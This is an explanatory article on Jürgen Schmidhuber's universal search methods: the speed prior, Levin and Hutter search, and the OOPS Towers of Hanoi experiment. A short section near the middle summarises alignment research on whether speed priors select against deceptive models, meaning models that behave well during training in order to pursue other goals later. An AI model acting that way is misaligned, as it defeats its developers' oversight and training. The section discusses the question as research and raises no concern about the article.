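# Jürgen Schmidhuber's universal problem solvers: the speed prior, OOPS and PowerPlay

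## The search for a general learner before 2002

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a computer scientist who became known for his work on neural networks. He is a professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and a scientific director of IDSIA, Switzerland's Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research. He became chief scientific advisor to the Tokyo company Sakana AI in September 2026, according to its *The Next Frontier* (2026).

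Between 2000 and 2013, Schmidhuber proposed three general methods for machines that learn to solve any problem a computer can solve. The speed prior, a rule for predicting data, favours explanations that are quick to compute. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, searches for programs and reuses its earlier solutions. PowerPlay invents its own tasks. All three grew out of two aims he had pursued since his student days, and out of older mathematics about searching through all possible programs.

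The older aim is a learner that improves its own way of learning. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987), his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Schmidhuber argued that no small set of fixed algorithms captures what learning is, and that a learner should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. The learner should also improve the method it uses to improve those strategies. One part of the thesis, as Schmidhuber (2026) recounts in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, applied genetic programming (breeding programs by variation and selection) to itself, to breed better ways of breeding programs. This was more a sketch than a working system. Schmidhuber conceded at the time that his few experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available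 computers were too weak. He later estimated that computing cost about 100 million times as much then as in 2026.

The other aim, from 1990, concerns where a learner's problems come from. Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, and traditional methods explored by simple means such as random actions. Schmidhuber's alternative, which he reviews in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), used two neural networks. A world model learned to predict the effects of actions. A controller chose the actions and received reward in proportion to the model's errors, which steered it towards situations the model could not yet predict. But white noise on a television screen stays unpredictable, so a controller could keep collecting reward by watching it while the model learned nothing. In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the controller for improvements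 in the model's predictions instead of for the size of its errors. By 1997 the experiments had become programs. Two halves of one learner jointly proposed a computation and bet on its yes-or-no outcome, and the winner took reward from the loser.

### Problems as searches through programs

A program is a finite string of symbols, which one can always write in bits. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. One such machine is enough for the whole theory, because it can imitate any other computer if its input includes a description of that computer.

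Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* defines a problem as a checking procedure that takes any string of symbols and returns 1 if the string is a solution and 0 if not. For the problem "find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051", the procedure multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with 8,051. If a solution exists (here 83 and 97), some program prints it, even if that program only contains the solution written out in full. Usually there are more interesting programs too, such as one that tries out divisors and would also work for other numbers. Anyone who runs all programs and passes their outputs to the checking procedure will therefore eventually find a solution if one exists, without any insight into the problem.

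There are infinitely many programs, many of them never stop, and no general procedure can tell in advance which ones these are. A search therefore cannot run each program to completion before starting the next. It needs a rule for dividing its time, and the rule has to favour some programs over others. This preference is called the bias, and it is expressed as a probability P(p) for each program p, fixed before the search tests p.

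### The Solomonoff prior

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff had worked out a natural preference of this kind in the 1960s, for the purpose of prediction. His prior gives every data sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), taken over all programs p whose output starts with x,

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that useless bits at the end do not produce new entries.) One can picture a universal computer that reads its program from coin tosses. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 1/1,024, one of 20 bits with probability of about one in a million, and M(x) is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x. To predict the next bit after x, one compares M(x0) with M(x1). After a long run of 010101, the short program "print 01 forever" outweighs the longer programs that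 print the same run and then break the pattern.

Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ, which the predictor does not know. Then M(x) is never smaller than μ(x) times a constant that depends on μ but not on x. Solomonoff showed that the expected deviations of his predictions from the correct ones therefore add up to a finite total, however long the sequence runs. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) takes this as the theoretical optimum for prediction and the starting point for his own work.

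No program can compute M exactly. Computing M(x) requires knowing whether each program's output will ever start with x, and a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print x later. Running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each one that produces x, gives an estimate that rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how far it still has to rise. Schmidhuber's speed prior is a computable alternative that lowers a program's weight for its running time as well as its length.

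### Levin search

Prediction by Solomonoff's rule must weigh all programs, whereas a checkable problem is solved as soon as one program prints a correct answer. Leonid Levin, then a young mathematician in Moscow, used this difference in a two-page 1973 paper. Levin recalls being excited by how Andrei Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had used the universal computer to define information and randomness. He noticed that similar constructions yield an algorithm for a tiling puzzle that is optimal up to a constant factor. All search problems of this kind can be translated into that puzzle, so the result applies to them too.

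*Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, illustrates the idea with two ways of searching a game tree, depth-first and breadth-first. Someone who does not know which is faster can run both at half speed and will wait at most twice as long as with the faster one alone. That delay is often small compared with the time lost by choosing the wrong method. Breadth-first search needs much more storage, and Schmidhuber notes that it can slow down by a factor of 10,000 or more once its data spill over from memory to disk.

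With infinitely many programs, equal shares are impossible. Levin search gives each program a share of the time equal to its probability P(p), for instance 2^(−l(p)). It proceeds as follows:

1. Set a time limit T = 1.
2. Run each program p for at most P(p)·T steps, including the time for checking its output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

In any one round only finitely many programs run at all, since P(p)·T is less than a single step for the rest.

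Suppose that the best program p for some class of problems needs f(k) steps on a problem of size k. Nobody has to know p or f in advance. The search succeeds at the latest in the round where P(p)·T first exceeds f(k). Because T doubles each round, it is then at most 2·f(k)/P(p). The shares of all programs add up to no more than 1, so a round with limit T takes at most T steps, and the limits of all earlier rounds add up to less than T. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4·f(k)/P(p) steps, not counting the overhead of switching between programs. Its running time is of order f(k)/P(p), and the factor 1/P(p) does not depend on the size of the problem.

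### Optimal and still slow

A 20-bit program, with P = 2^(−20), that needs 1,000 steps will finish in the round where the limit T is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, because its share of that round is 1,024 steps. The whole search takes at most twice that limit, or about two seconds on a machine that executes a billion steps a second.

Each extra bit in the program doubles the time the search may take. For a program of 500 bits, about as much as 60 typed characters, the factor is 2^500, which has 151 digits. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." For the same 1,000 steps of useful work, the search may take 37 minutes if the program has 30 bits, 26 days if it has 40 and 73 years if it has 50.

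Complexity theorists mostly disregard such factors. They study how the running time grows with k, and 2^500·f(k) grows just as f(k) does. Levin search is asymptotically optimal in this sense, which means it is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor that may be huge but does not grow with problem size. Such a method can still be very slow. Suppose the 500-bit program needs k² steps, and brute force means trying 2^k possible answers one after another. Levin search is faster than brute force only when k is above roughly 520, and by then either method needs more than 10^156 steps.

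A cruder schedule is also optimal up to a constant factor. It numbers all programs and runs the first at every second step, the second at every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program number 100 then gets one step in 2^100, a far smaller share than Levin's rule would give it. Yet the schedule is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, as Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Levin search is itself a program on the list, so it receives a fixed fraction of the steps.

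For a searcher with a limited amount of time, Schmidhuber put forward a stricter standard. A bias-optimal searcher spends on no candidate program more than its probability times the total search time. His formal definition allows for a slowdown n. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T_max, it is certain to solve any problem r that has a solution program p with running time

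t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r)·T_max / n.

Here P(p | r) is the probability that the bias assigns to p when the problem is r, and "bias-optimal" without a number means n = 1. The bound of 4·f(k)/P(p) makes Levin search 4-bias-optimal, again ignoring the overhead. Because n is a stated number, any huge constant would be visible. But the definition takes the bias as given, so a bias-optimal searcher can still be very slow if the bias is poor. If P assigns the only working program a probability of 2^(−500), the searcher may need 2^500 times that program's running time.

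### Hutter's search and AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, addressed both the large factor and the need for a quick check. Checking an answer can take about as long as finding it, as in Hutter's example of multiplying two large matrices. Hutter replaced the check with mathematical proof. His method starts from a formal specification of the problem and splits the machine's time three ways. It spends 10% listing all proofs in a formal system and selecting those that show some program p meets the specification and runs within some time bound t_p. It spends another 10% computing these bounds for the input x, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far.

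The running time of Hutter's method is at most 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p, x) + c_p, for every program p that provably solves the problem within t_p(x) steps. The middle term accounts for computing the time bound and usually matters little for large inputs. If there is a provably correct way to multiply n × n matrices in n² log n steps, Hutter's method already matches it up to a factor of 5 and an additive constant, even though nobody knows the algorithm. Schmidhuber reports that the factor can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

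The method reduces the multiplicative factor but adds a constant, c_p, which grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. Even a formal proof of 500 bits, which would be remarkably short, brings back the number 2^500, now as a fixed amount of computation to complete before the method's advantage appears. A machine that keeps its list of proofs does this work only once, on the first input. Hutter himself calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". The result also excludes programs that work but have no proof. This is unavoidable because, by a theorem of Manuel Blum, some problems have an endless series of ever faster programs and no fastest one.

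In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action with a theoretical agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could generate its observations and rewards, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Like the prior, AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter also described a computable version that competes only with agents of at most l bits and t steps, and its running time is on the order of t·2^l.

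All of these methods have an exponential factor because there are up to 2^l programs of length l and no information about which to try first. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) was still studying whether a polynomial could replace the exponential in Levin's result. Schmidhuber regarded both Levin's and Hutter's searches as academic exercises that show how little asymptotic statements can mean in practice.

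### Learning from earlier problems

The factor 1/P(p) depends on the bias as well as the problem, and having solved related problems gives grounds for a better bias. Suppose a new problem calls for a 60-bit program, 40 bits of which repeat the solution to an earlier problem. If an 8-bit instruction could call up the stored solution, the program would shrink to 28 bits and the search would be 2^32 (about four billion) times shorter. This gain does not show up in asymptotic analysis, because it only replaces one constant with another. Levin's and Hutter's methods therefore do not adapt the bias, and start every new problem with the original one.

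Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering had tried to remedy this in 1997 with adaptive Levin search, which raised the probability of each program that solved a problem, by a set learning rate, and lowered the probabilities of its rivals. A variant with a restricted programming language solved tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings, and on which traditional reinforcement learning failed. The size of the adjustment was arbitrary, however, and a change of bias that suited one problem could make the search on the next slower than with the original P. The rule for adjusting the bias was also fixed, which fell short of what Schmidhuber had called for in his 1987 thesis. It remained unclear whether experience with earlier problems could shrink the constant without losing the guarantee.

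## The speed prior: favouring explanations that are quick to compute

Solomonoff's prior weighs a program by its length, regardless of how long it runs. A program of a few hundred bits can keep every computer on Earth busy for a billion years, yet it gets the same weight as an equally long one that finishes within a microsecond. Schmidhuber objected that data this hard to compute are not simple in any ordinary sense, however short their description. He set out an alternative in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), a technical report on computable universes, and published it separately in 2002 as the speed prior.

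The speed prior starts from a postulate about all the data that even the most efficient method cannot compute within time t. Their combined probability is inversely proportional to t, so all data needing more than a million steps together get a thousandth of the probability of all data needing more than a thousand. Schmidhuber does not derive this postulate from a more basic principle. In *Speed Prior*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, he supports it by pointing out that most files on an ordinary computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days.

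### How the prior weighs a program

The "most efficient method" here is Levin search without the checking of answers. In phase i, the round with time limit 2^i, every program p of length l, up to i bits, runs for 2^(i−l) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so by the postulate it should count half as much. This gives the speed prior

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i)·S_i(x), taken over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …,

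where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that have produced output starting with x by phase i. As in Solomonoff's prior, a program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete.

Suppose two programs produce the same data. Program A is 10 bits long and needs 2^20 steps (about a million), while program B is 14 bits long and needs only 2^4, or 16. Solomonoff's weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−14), which favours A by 16 to 1. Under the speed prior, A first finishes in phase 30, when it is allotted 2^(30−10) = 2^20 steps, and it finishes again in every later phase, so it contributes 2^(−10)·(2^(−30) + 2^(−31) + …) = 2^(−39). B finishes from phase 18 onwards and contributes 2^(−14)·2^(−17) = 2^(−31), so the speed prior favours B by 256 to 1.

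A program of l bits that needs t steps contributes about 2^(−2l)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, and each extra bit divides it by four. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also gets less weight once it has finished. The speed prior therefore penalises long programs more than Solomonoff's prior does.

A coin-tossing machine produces the same probabilities. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, and if this takes i tosses, it sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a program whose bits it also chooses by tossing, and halves the limit each time the program reads another bit. S(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had used a closely related procedure to search for the connection weights of small neural networks. On several toy problems, the networks it found from a few training examples did extremely well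 on new examples, and he reports that traditional learning algorithms could not match them.

### What Schmidhuber proved

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, S can be computed to any desired accuracy. All phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k) to S(x), so the error after k phases is at most 2^(−k). The data in the example have a probability of at least 2^(−31), so 41 phases are enough to compute that probability to within a thousandth of its value.

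Schmidhuber also showed that the contribution of slow programs becomes negligible as data accumulate. Suppose some program prints the first n bits of a sequence within n² steps. Programs that need n³ steps or more cannot finish before phase log₂(n³), so together they contribute at most about 2/n³. The fast program contributes a fixed fraction of 1/n². The slow programs' share of the total therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n, however many there are. So a predictor that uses S should expect the continuation with the lowest Levin complexity, which is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p) among the programs that produce it. In the example, A scores 30 and B scores 18.

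These results need a stronger assumption about the source of the data than Solomonoff's. He required only that the probabilities be computable, so the data could be as random as coin tosses. Schmidhuber assumed that a deterministic program generates the entire sequence, so any randomness in it is only apparent. For his guarantee on prediction, he also assumed that the data come from S or from a distribution S′ that S dominates, meaning that S(x) is always at least some positive constant times S′(x). The second case covers a source that computes its data inefficiently or on a different kind of machine.

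Under these assumptions, Hutter's general prediction bounds apply to S. If the best possible predictor accumulates a total loss L (a penalty for wrong predictions), the loss of a predictor using S exceeds L by at most order √L. Schmidhuber also proposed replacing Solomonoff's prior with S in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. The resulting agent, AIS, learns to predict its surroundings correctly as long as S dominates the distribution that generates them.

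### Error bounds and computing time

The guarantee was of limited use to someone who had no reason to think that the data came from a source resembling S, and Schmidhuber had given no estimate of how long computing S would take. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, took up both questions. They introduced a variant,

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x), taken over all programs p whose output starts with x,

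where t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to print x. Length now counts only once. In the example A gets 2^(−30) and B gets 2^(−18), a lead of 4,096 to 1 for the fast program. The variant satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, and slow explanations drop out of it in the same way.

Their error bound covers data from any distribution μ that some program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Let L be the expected loss over n predictions of an ideal predictor that knows μ. The predictor based on S_Kt loses at most 2D + 2√(L·D) more, where D grows no faster than log n. For Solomonoff's predictor, D would be a constant. If μ describes a biased coin, L grows in proportion to n and the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), so its share of the total shrinks toward zero as n grows.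 If the data contain no randomness, L is zero and the number of errors grows at most logarithmically.

For Schmidhuber's original prior, Filan and colleagues proved the same logarithmic limit on errors when a deterministic program generates the data in polynomial time. For random data, their proof gives no useful bound because program length counts twice. A typical run of n fair coin tosses has no description much shorter than n bits. Its true probability is 2^(−n), but the proof guarantees only that S gives it at least about 2^(−2n). The resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n, and even a predictor that is wrong every time satisfies a bound like that. Filan and colleagues suspect that the original prior has no guarantee for random data comparable to their variant's, but left the question open.

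The variant, S_Kt, has a better guarantee but takes longer to compute. Approximating the original S for n bits of data takes time exponential in n. The proposed method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, of the form 2^(2^n), because long programs with short running times keep contributing, so the search has to go much further before it can ignore the rest.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Suppose that a fast program could approximate one of them. One could then generate a sequence by using this program at every step to find the more likely bit and writing down the other. The sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on it, but by construction it is wrong at every step. For the same reason, any predictor that succeeds on every sequence of a certain computational difficulty cannot itself be that easy to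 compute. An older method by Vladimir Vovk, from 1989, does run in polynomial time, but its user has to choose a polynomial time limit in advance, and it can fail on data that need more time.

If a polynomial-time program generated the sequence, comparing the two possible next bits takes polynomial time with the original prior, S, but exponential time with S_Kt. The constant is again enormous, because the bound on the number of steps contains the factor 2^(2l), where l is the length of the program that generated the data. This factor is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and 2^1000 for a 500-bit program. Schmidhuber made universal prediction computable, but nobody could run it on data whose explanation is more than a few dozen bits long.

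Later theory connects this difficulty with cryptography. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses a related prior that sets a fixed time limit for programs. Roughly speaking, its probabilities can be computed efficiently only if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. The paper avoids this problem by drawing approximate samples from the prior without computing any probabilities. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) argues that penalising long computations does not help find good programs, and that there is no known way to search the space of all programs effectively. It replaces programs with circuits, which are fixed networks of logical operations. Levin complexity remains in use, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) studies it together with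 a version for programs that may use random bits.

### Predictions about the universe

Schmidhuber also applied the speed prior to physics. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had suggested in 1969 that the universe is a computation running on a grid of simple machines. Schmidhuber added the assumption that a "Great Programmer" with limited resources runs all possible universes by the most efficient method. An observer inside one of them should then treat that universe's history as a sample from the speed prior S, or from a prior that S dominates.

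Under the speed prior, the universe will probably not get many times older than it is now, since the chance that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). This assumes that later states are about as easy to compute as earlier ones.

Apparent randomness in nature must come from a fast pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output only looks random, like the digits of π. Neutron decay, which physicists regard as pure chance, would then follow a discoverable rule. So would measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. Schmidhuber expected the rule behind these correlations to be nonlocal, linking distant events directly.

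He also predicted that large-scale quantum computing "will not work well". Describing the state of 300 quantum bits can take 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A history in which such machines do useful work would be very slow to compute on an ordinary computer, so it has a low probability under S. In the lecture he limited the prediction to universal quantum computers of the kind that could break codes, excluding machines that simulate other quantum systems.

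The main objection is that the argument is largely circular. Running time depends on the machine. Ordinary computers can simulate one another without much delay, but nobody knows a fast way for them to simulate a quantum computer. If S were defined using a quantum computer, large quantum computations would be quick and the prediction would no longer follow. Testing the prediction therefore tests the assumption that the universe runs on a classical machine, and the speed prior provides no independent reason to believe that assumption. Schmidhuber's own reasons for it are that no physical evidence contradicts it and that it makes for a simpler theory.

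The prediction about randomness is also hard to test. Finding a rule behind neutron decay would confirm it, but failing to find one would prove little, because the search could take arbitrarily long. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, and suggests that there is no evidence so far mainly because few people have looked.

Quantum computing offers a clearer test. In 2024 Google's researchers reported that the error rate of a protected quantum bit on their Willow chip fell by about half with each increase in the size of the error-correcting code. Large quantum computers depend on this kind of improvement, so the result counts against Schmidhuber's prediction but does not refute it. A quantum computer that could break the encryption in common use would contradict the prediction directly, but none was publicly known in late 2026.

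### Speed priors and deceptive models

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have borrowed the speed prior for a purpose Schmidhuber did not have in mind. They worry that training could produce a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. *Deception I ain't got time for that* points out that such a model has to spend computation on planning its deception, so a training process that favours fast programs might select against it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that favouring simplicity alone could be dangerous, because the simplest goal might be a bad one that survives training only through deception, and that a well-tuned preference for speed would largely prevent this. However, an earlier post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the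 program that solves a task with the least computation may work by searching for another program, which may itself be deceptive. It is also uncertain how well the argument for speed applies to real neural networks. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the proposals, warns that many of the arguments lack formal proofs.

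## OOPS: reusing earlier solutions, 2002 to 2004

Schmidhuber first described the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, in a technical report of July 2002. Adaptive Levin search changed the probabilities of programs after each success, whereas OOPS keeps the solutions themselves. It works through a list of tasks in a given order. Whenever a program succeeds, OOPS freezes it, so later programs can read, copy or call it but cannot change it.

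Freezing a solution does not make any other program less probable. Suppose a program contains an instruction to run the third frozen program. If only two programs are frozen, the instruction causes an error and the program stops. Once a third is frozen, the same program can continue and may turn out to be useful, and its probability is the same as before. Schmidhuber concludes that stored solutions can greatly shorten a search but lengthen it only slightly.

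### Continuations and fresh starts

Programs in OOPS are self-delimiting, and the computer runs each one while the search is still writing it. When execution reaches the last instruction so far, the program requests another, and OOPS tries the possible instructions one after the other. Each has a probability, and the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. For task n, OOPS proceeds as follows:

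1. Set a time limit T = 2.
2. Spend at most T/2 on a Levin search among programs that begin with the latest successful program. Test them on task n only.
3. Spend at most T/2 on a Levin search among fresh programs, which may begin in any way. Test them on all tasks from 1 to n.
4. If neither search succeeds, double T and return to step 2. Otherwise freeze the solution and move on to the next task.

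The goal is a single program that solves every task so far, but step 2 skips testing a continuation on the old tasks because any continuation that solves task n also solves the earlier ones. The latest successful program solved tasks 1 to n − 1 using only the instructions it already had. Those instructions can no longer change, so on the old tasks the program will run exactly as it did before and never reach the instructions that OOPS adds at the end. The added instructions run only on a new task that takes the program past its old end.

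A program that grows in this way can turn into a patchwork of special cases. Fresh programs have to split their time among all n tasks, but one of them may replace the patchwork with a shorter program. If a user needs only the latest solution, such as a path through a maze that is shorter than the best one so far, fresh programs also need to be tested only on task n.

### Programs that change the search

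Each task has its own working memory, which also holds the current probabilities for the next instruction. A running program can change these probabilities before it requests that instruction, and the search then uses the new values when extending the program. The program can base the changes on frozen code, for example by favouring instructions that occur in an earlier solution.

OOPS allots time by the same rule to programs that improve the search and programs that work on the task directly, so it searches for solutions and for better ways to search in a single process. It can thus discover its own rules for learning from success, which brings it closer to what Schmidhuber had called for in 1987. However, a program's changes to the search probabilities apply only to continuations of that program, and OOPS restores the old probabilities before it tries an alternative.

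This restoring is part of a procedure that lets the search run on a computer with limited memory. OOPS follows one program at a time, adding instructions until the program causes an error or its running time exceeds its probability times the time limit. It then goes back to the last instruction that has an untried alternative. Before a program first changes a memory cell, OOPS saves the old value, so undoing the changes takes no longer than making them. With several tasks, the program executes one instruction on each in turn, and OOPS can discard the program as soon as it fails on any task.

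### The factor of eight

Let p be a program that solves the current tasks in k steps, and let P(p) be its probability given the code frozen so far. An ideal searcher with the same bias needs k/P(p) steps to find p. OOPS loses up to a factor of 2 because it spends only half its time on the search that contains p. It loses another factor of 2 because it has to find the right time limit by doubling, and a third factor of 2 because it must undo the changes that programs make. OOPS therefore needs at most 8k/P(p) steps, which makes it 8-bias-optimal. On the computers of the time, Schmidhuber expected the total slowdown to stay below about 100, including the overhead of measuring time and switching between tasks.

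His count is slightly too low, because doubling the time limit can slow the search by a factor of 4, as it does in Levin search, and the total would then be 16. Either factor is small and does not depend on the task.

The guarantee compares OOPS only with searchers that have the same instructions, probabilities and frozen programs, and a poor bias slows them all. The guarantee applies to each task separately and does not cover the choice or order of tasks. Schmidhuber acknowledged that a badly chosen series of preparatory tasks might take longer than solving the final task alone. He also expected useful pieces of code to become harder to find as the store grows, because a program needs more instructions to compute their addresses. Much of a later program would then be knowledge about how to use earlier ones.

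### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a 1.5 GHz personal computer, with a programming language modelled on Forth, known for its very compact programs. The language had 73 initial instructions, five of them specific to the tasks. The main goal was to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program, which calls itself on smaller versions of the problem, solves every case. It moves n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it.

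OOPS did not get past three disks in a week when given only the Hanoi tasks. Schmidhuber therefore put 30 easier tasks first, to teach it something about recursion. The n-th task required a program that could write k 1s followed by k 2s for every k up to n. OOPS solved n = 1 within a second, n = 2 after about 10 seconds and n = 3 after about a minute. n = 4 and n = 5 took almost an hour. Each time it lengthened the same program, which ended up with more than 25 instructions. After about 0.3 days, OOPS found a new program of five instructions that solved every task up to n = 6. The program wrote a 1, called itself with k reduced by one, and wrote a 2. This works for any k, so OOPS completed the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds.

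OOPS then turned to the Hanoi tasks and solved the one-disk case almost immediately. It solved the two-disk case more than a day into the experiment and the three-disk case on about the third day. The three-disk program was again a general solution, so OOPS needed no further search for the other 27 tasks, but running the program on them added about a quarter to the total time. The whole experiment took about four days and tested 94 billion program beginnings. Most were very short, with fewer than four executed instructions on average.

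The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three produce the number 2 and use it to raise the probabilities of all instructions that occur in the second frozen program, which was the general solution for the 1s and 2s. The other seven, four of which the first three made more probable, build the recursive procedure. Without the increase, these seven would have had a combined probability of 4.5·10^(−14). The complete program had a probability of 9.3·10^(−11), about 2,000 times higher, even though it was three instructions longer. Schmidhuber estimated that the search would have taken several years without this increase.

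### How much the designer supplied

The result depended heavily on choices Schmidhuber made by hand, which he lists openly. Each task provided the number of disks and a number for each peg. Task-specific instructions moved a disk and swapped the roles of the pegs. He had also written three instructions for building recursive procedures. One began a procedure that stopped when its counter reached zero and otherwise lowered the counter by one, another made the procedure call itself, and the third completed and ran it. OOPS had to discover how to combine these parts, but not how to construct a recursion from basic operations.

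Before the Hanoi tasks, he also raised the probabilities of six instructions from 1/73 to about 1/7 each, so any new program had an 87% chance of starting with one of them. The six included the instruction that raises the probabilities of earlier code and the two that produced the number 2 for it. By the paper's arithmetic, the ten-instruction program would have had a probability of only about 2.5·10^(−17) without these adjustments. The seven essential instructions alone would have had 9·10^(−14), so using the earlier solution in this way would have been worse than ignoring it.

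Schmidhuber notes that if the language had contained only the few instructions that the Hanoi procedure needs, all equally likely, the procedure would have had a probability of 1.2·10^(−6). OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk problem in under an hour without any preparatory tasks. This bias, chosen with hindsight, would have helped far more than the 30 easier tasks did.

Earlier reinforcement learning methods had reached three disks and another learning system had reached five, while planning programs on personal computers failed beyond about 15. Planners search through sequences of moves, which double in length with each disk, whereas OOPS searches through programs, and the recursive program is equally short for any number of disks. The step from three disks to 30 therefore shows the advantage of searching for programs, but is little evidence of how hard a program OOPS can find.

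### From "unbeatable" to "in a certain sense"

Schmidhuber's claims for OOPS became more modest between 2002 and 2004, though the algorithm and the experiment stayed essentially the same. The July 2002 version and the short conference paper, *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, both describe OOPS as "optimally fast". The July version and the December 2002 revision also describe the way it scales to large problems as "essentially unbeatable". In the 2004 journal version, OOPS is time-optimal only "in a certain sense" and scales "in bias-optimal fashion", and Schmidhuber adds that bias-optimality is a restricted notion that may not suit every situation. OOPS keeps looking for alternatives even after it has found the best possible program for all future tasks, and he corrected the share of time this can waste from half to three quarters.

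The more modest wording fits the guarantee better. "Unbeatable" is defensible, up to the small constant factor, among searchers with the same bias. But Schmidhuber himself calculated that OOPS does not handle large problems well, and a reader could easily take the word to mean that it does. He imagined a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. Within a minute it might find a program with 200 bits beyond what the frozen code supplies, if that program runs for 10^20 steps. With 300 new bits, by his figures, the search would take more than 10^21 years.

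For comparison, the probability of the Hanoi program corresponds to about 33 bits. OOPS can find a long program only if the sequence of tasks divides it into steps of roughly this size, each reusing earlier solutions.

### Related systems by Özkural

Eray Özkural, a computer scientist at Bilkent University in Ankara, tested the idea of reuse in similar systems but did not repeat the Hanoi experiment. His *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (2011) presents a program search that one can regard as an extension of OOPS. He points out that OOPS does not keep its altered probabilities from one task to the next. His system stores them permanently in a grammar that gives a probability to each way of building a program. It uses Scheme, a general-purpose programming language, with nearly all of its standard library, because he wanted a realistically large search space.

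In one test on 144 processor cores, the system had to find the inverses of the functions x, 1/x and √x. This took 17.3 seconds without learning between tasks and 10.0 seconds with it. The gain is modest, and three tasks are too few to show whether it would continue over a long series.

Özkural (2017) also explains in *Gigamachine* that a system can learn only a limited amount by adjusting a language's probabilities, because there are only so many of them to hold information. In the Hanoi run, for example, OOPS made the five instructions of the earlier solution more probable but kept no information about their order. Özkural's designs therefore also add complete solutions and recurring fragments to the grammar. OOPS can call and copy earlier programs too, but its Hanoi program did neither.

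Solomonoff advised that showing learning across a sequence of simple problems matters more than solving one difficult problem, according to Özkural's *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011). Schmidhuber's experiment was the kind he recommended, but its 60 tasks belonged to only two families, and knowledge passed from one family to the other only once. Özkural knew of no realistic experiments with long training sequences at the time.

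### Tasks that OOPS cannot handle

OOPS has to return to an earlier state each time it tries an alternative. This is easy in a simulation, but a real robot that has knocked over a glass cannot go back, and the guarantee then no longer fully applies.

OOPS also makes no predictions about future tasks. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials. In the tenth, it contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024, but a search for the policy that has worked best so far will still choose the left box. A good reinforcement learner should recognise the pattern and switch to the right box in time.

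OOPS needs an ordered series of tasks from outside, a limitation that gave the method its name. Given a single hard task, it does not generate easier ones whose solutions it could freeze first. In the experiment, Schmidhuber himself noticed that the Hanoi tasks were too hard and chose the 1s and 2s as preparation. His later method, *POWERPLAY* (2011), generates its own tasks and can use OOPS for its search.

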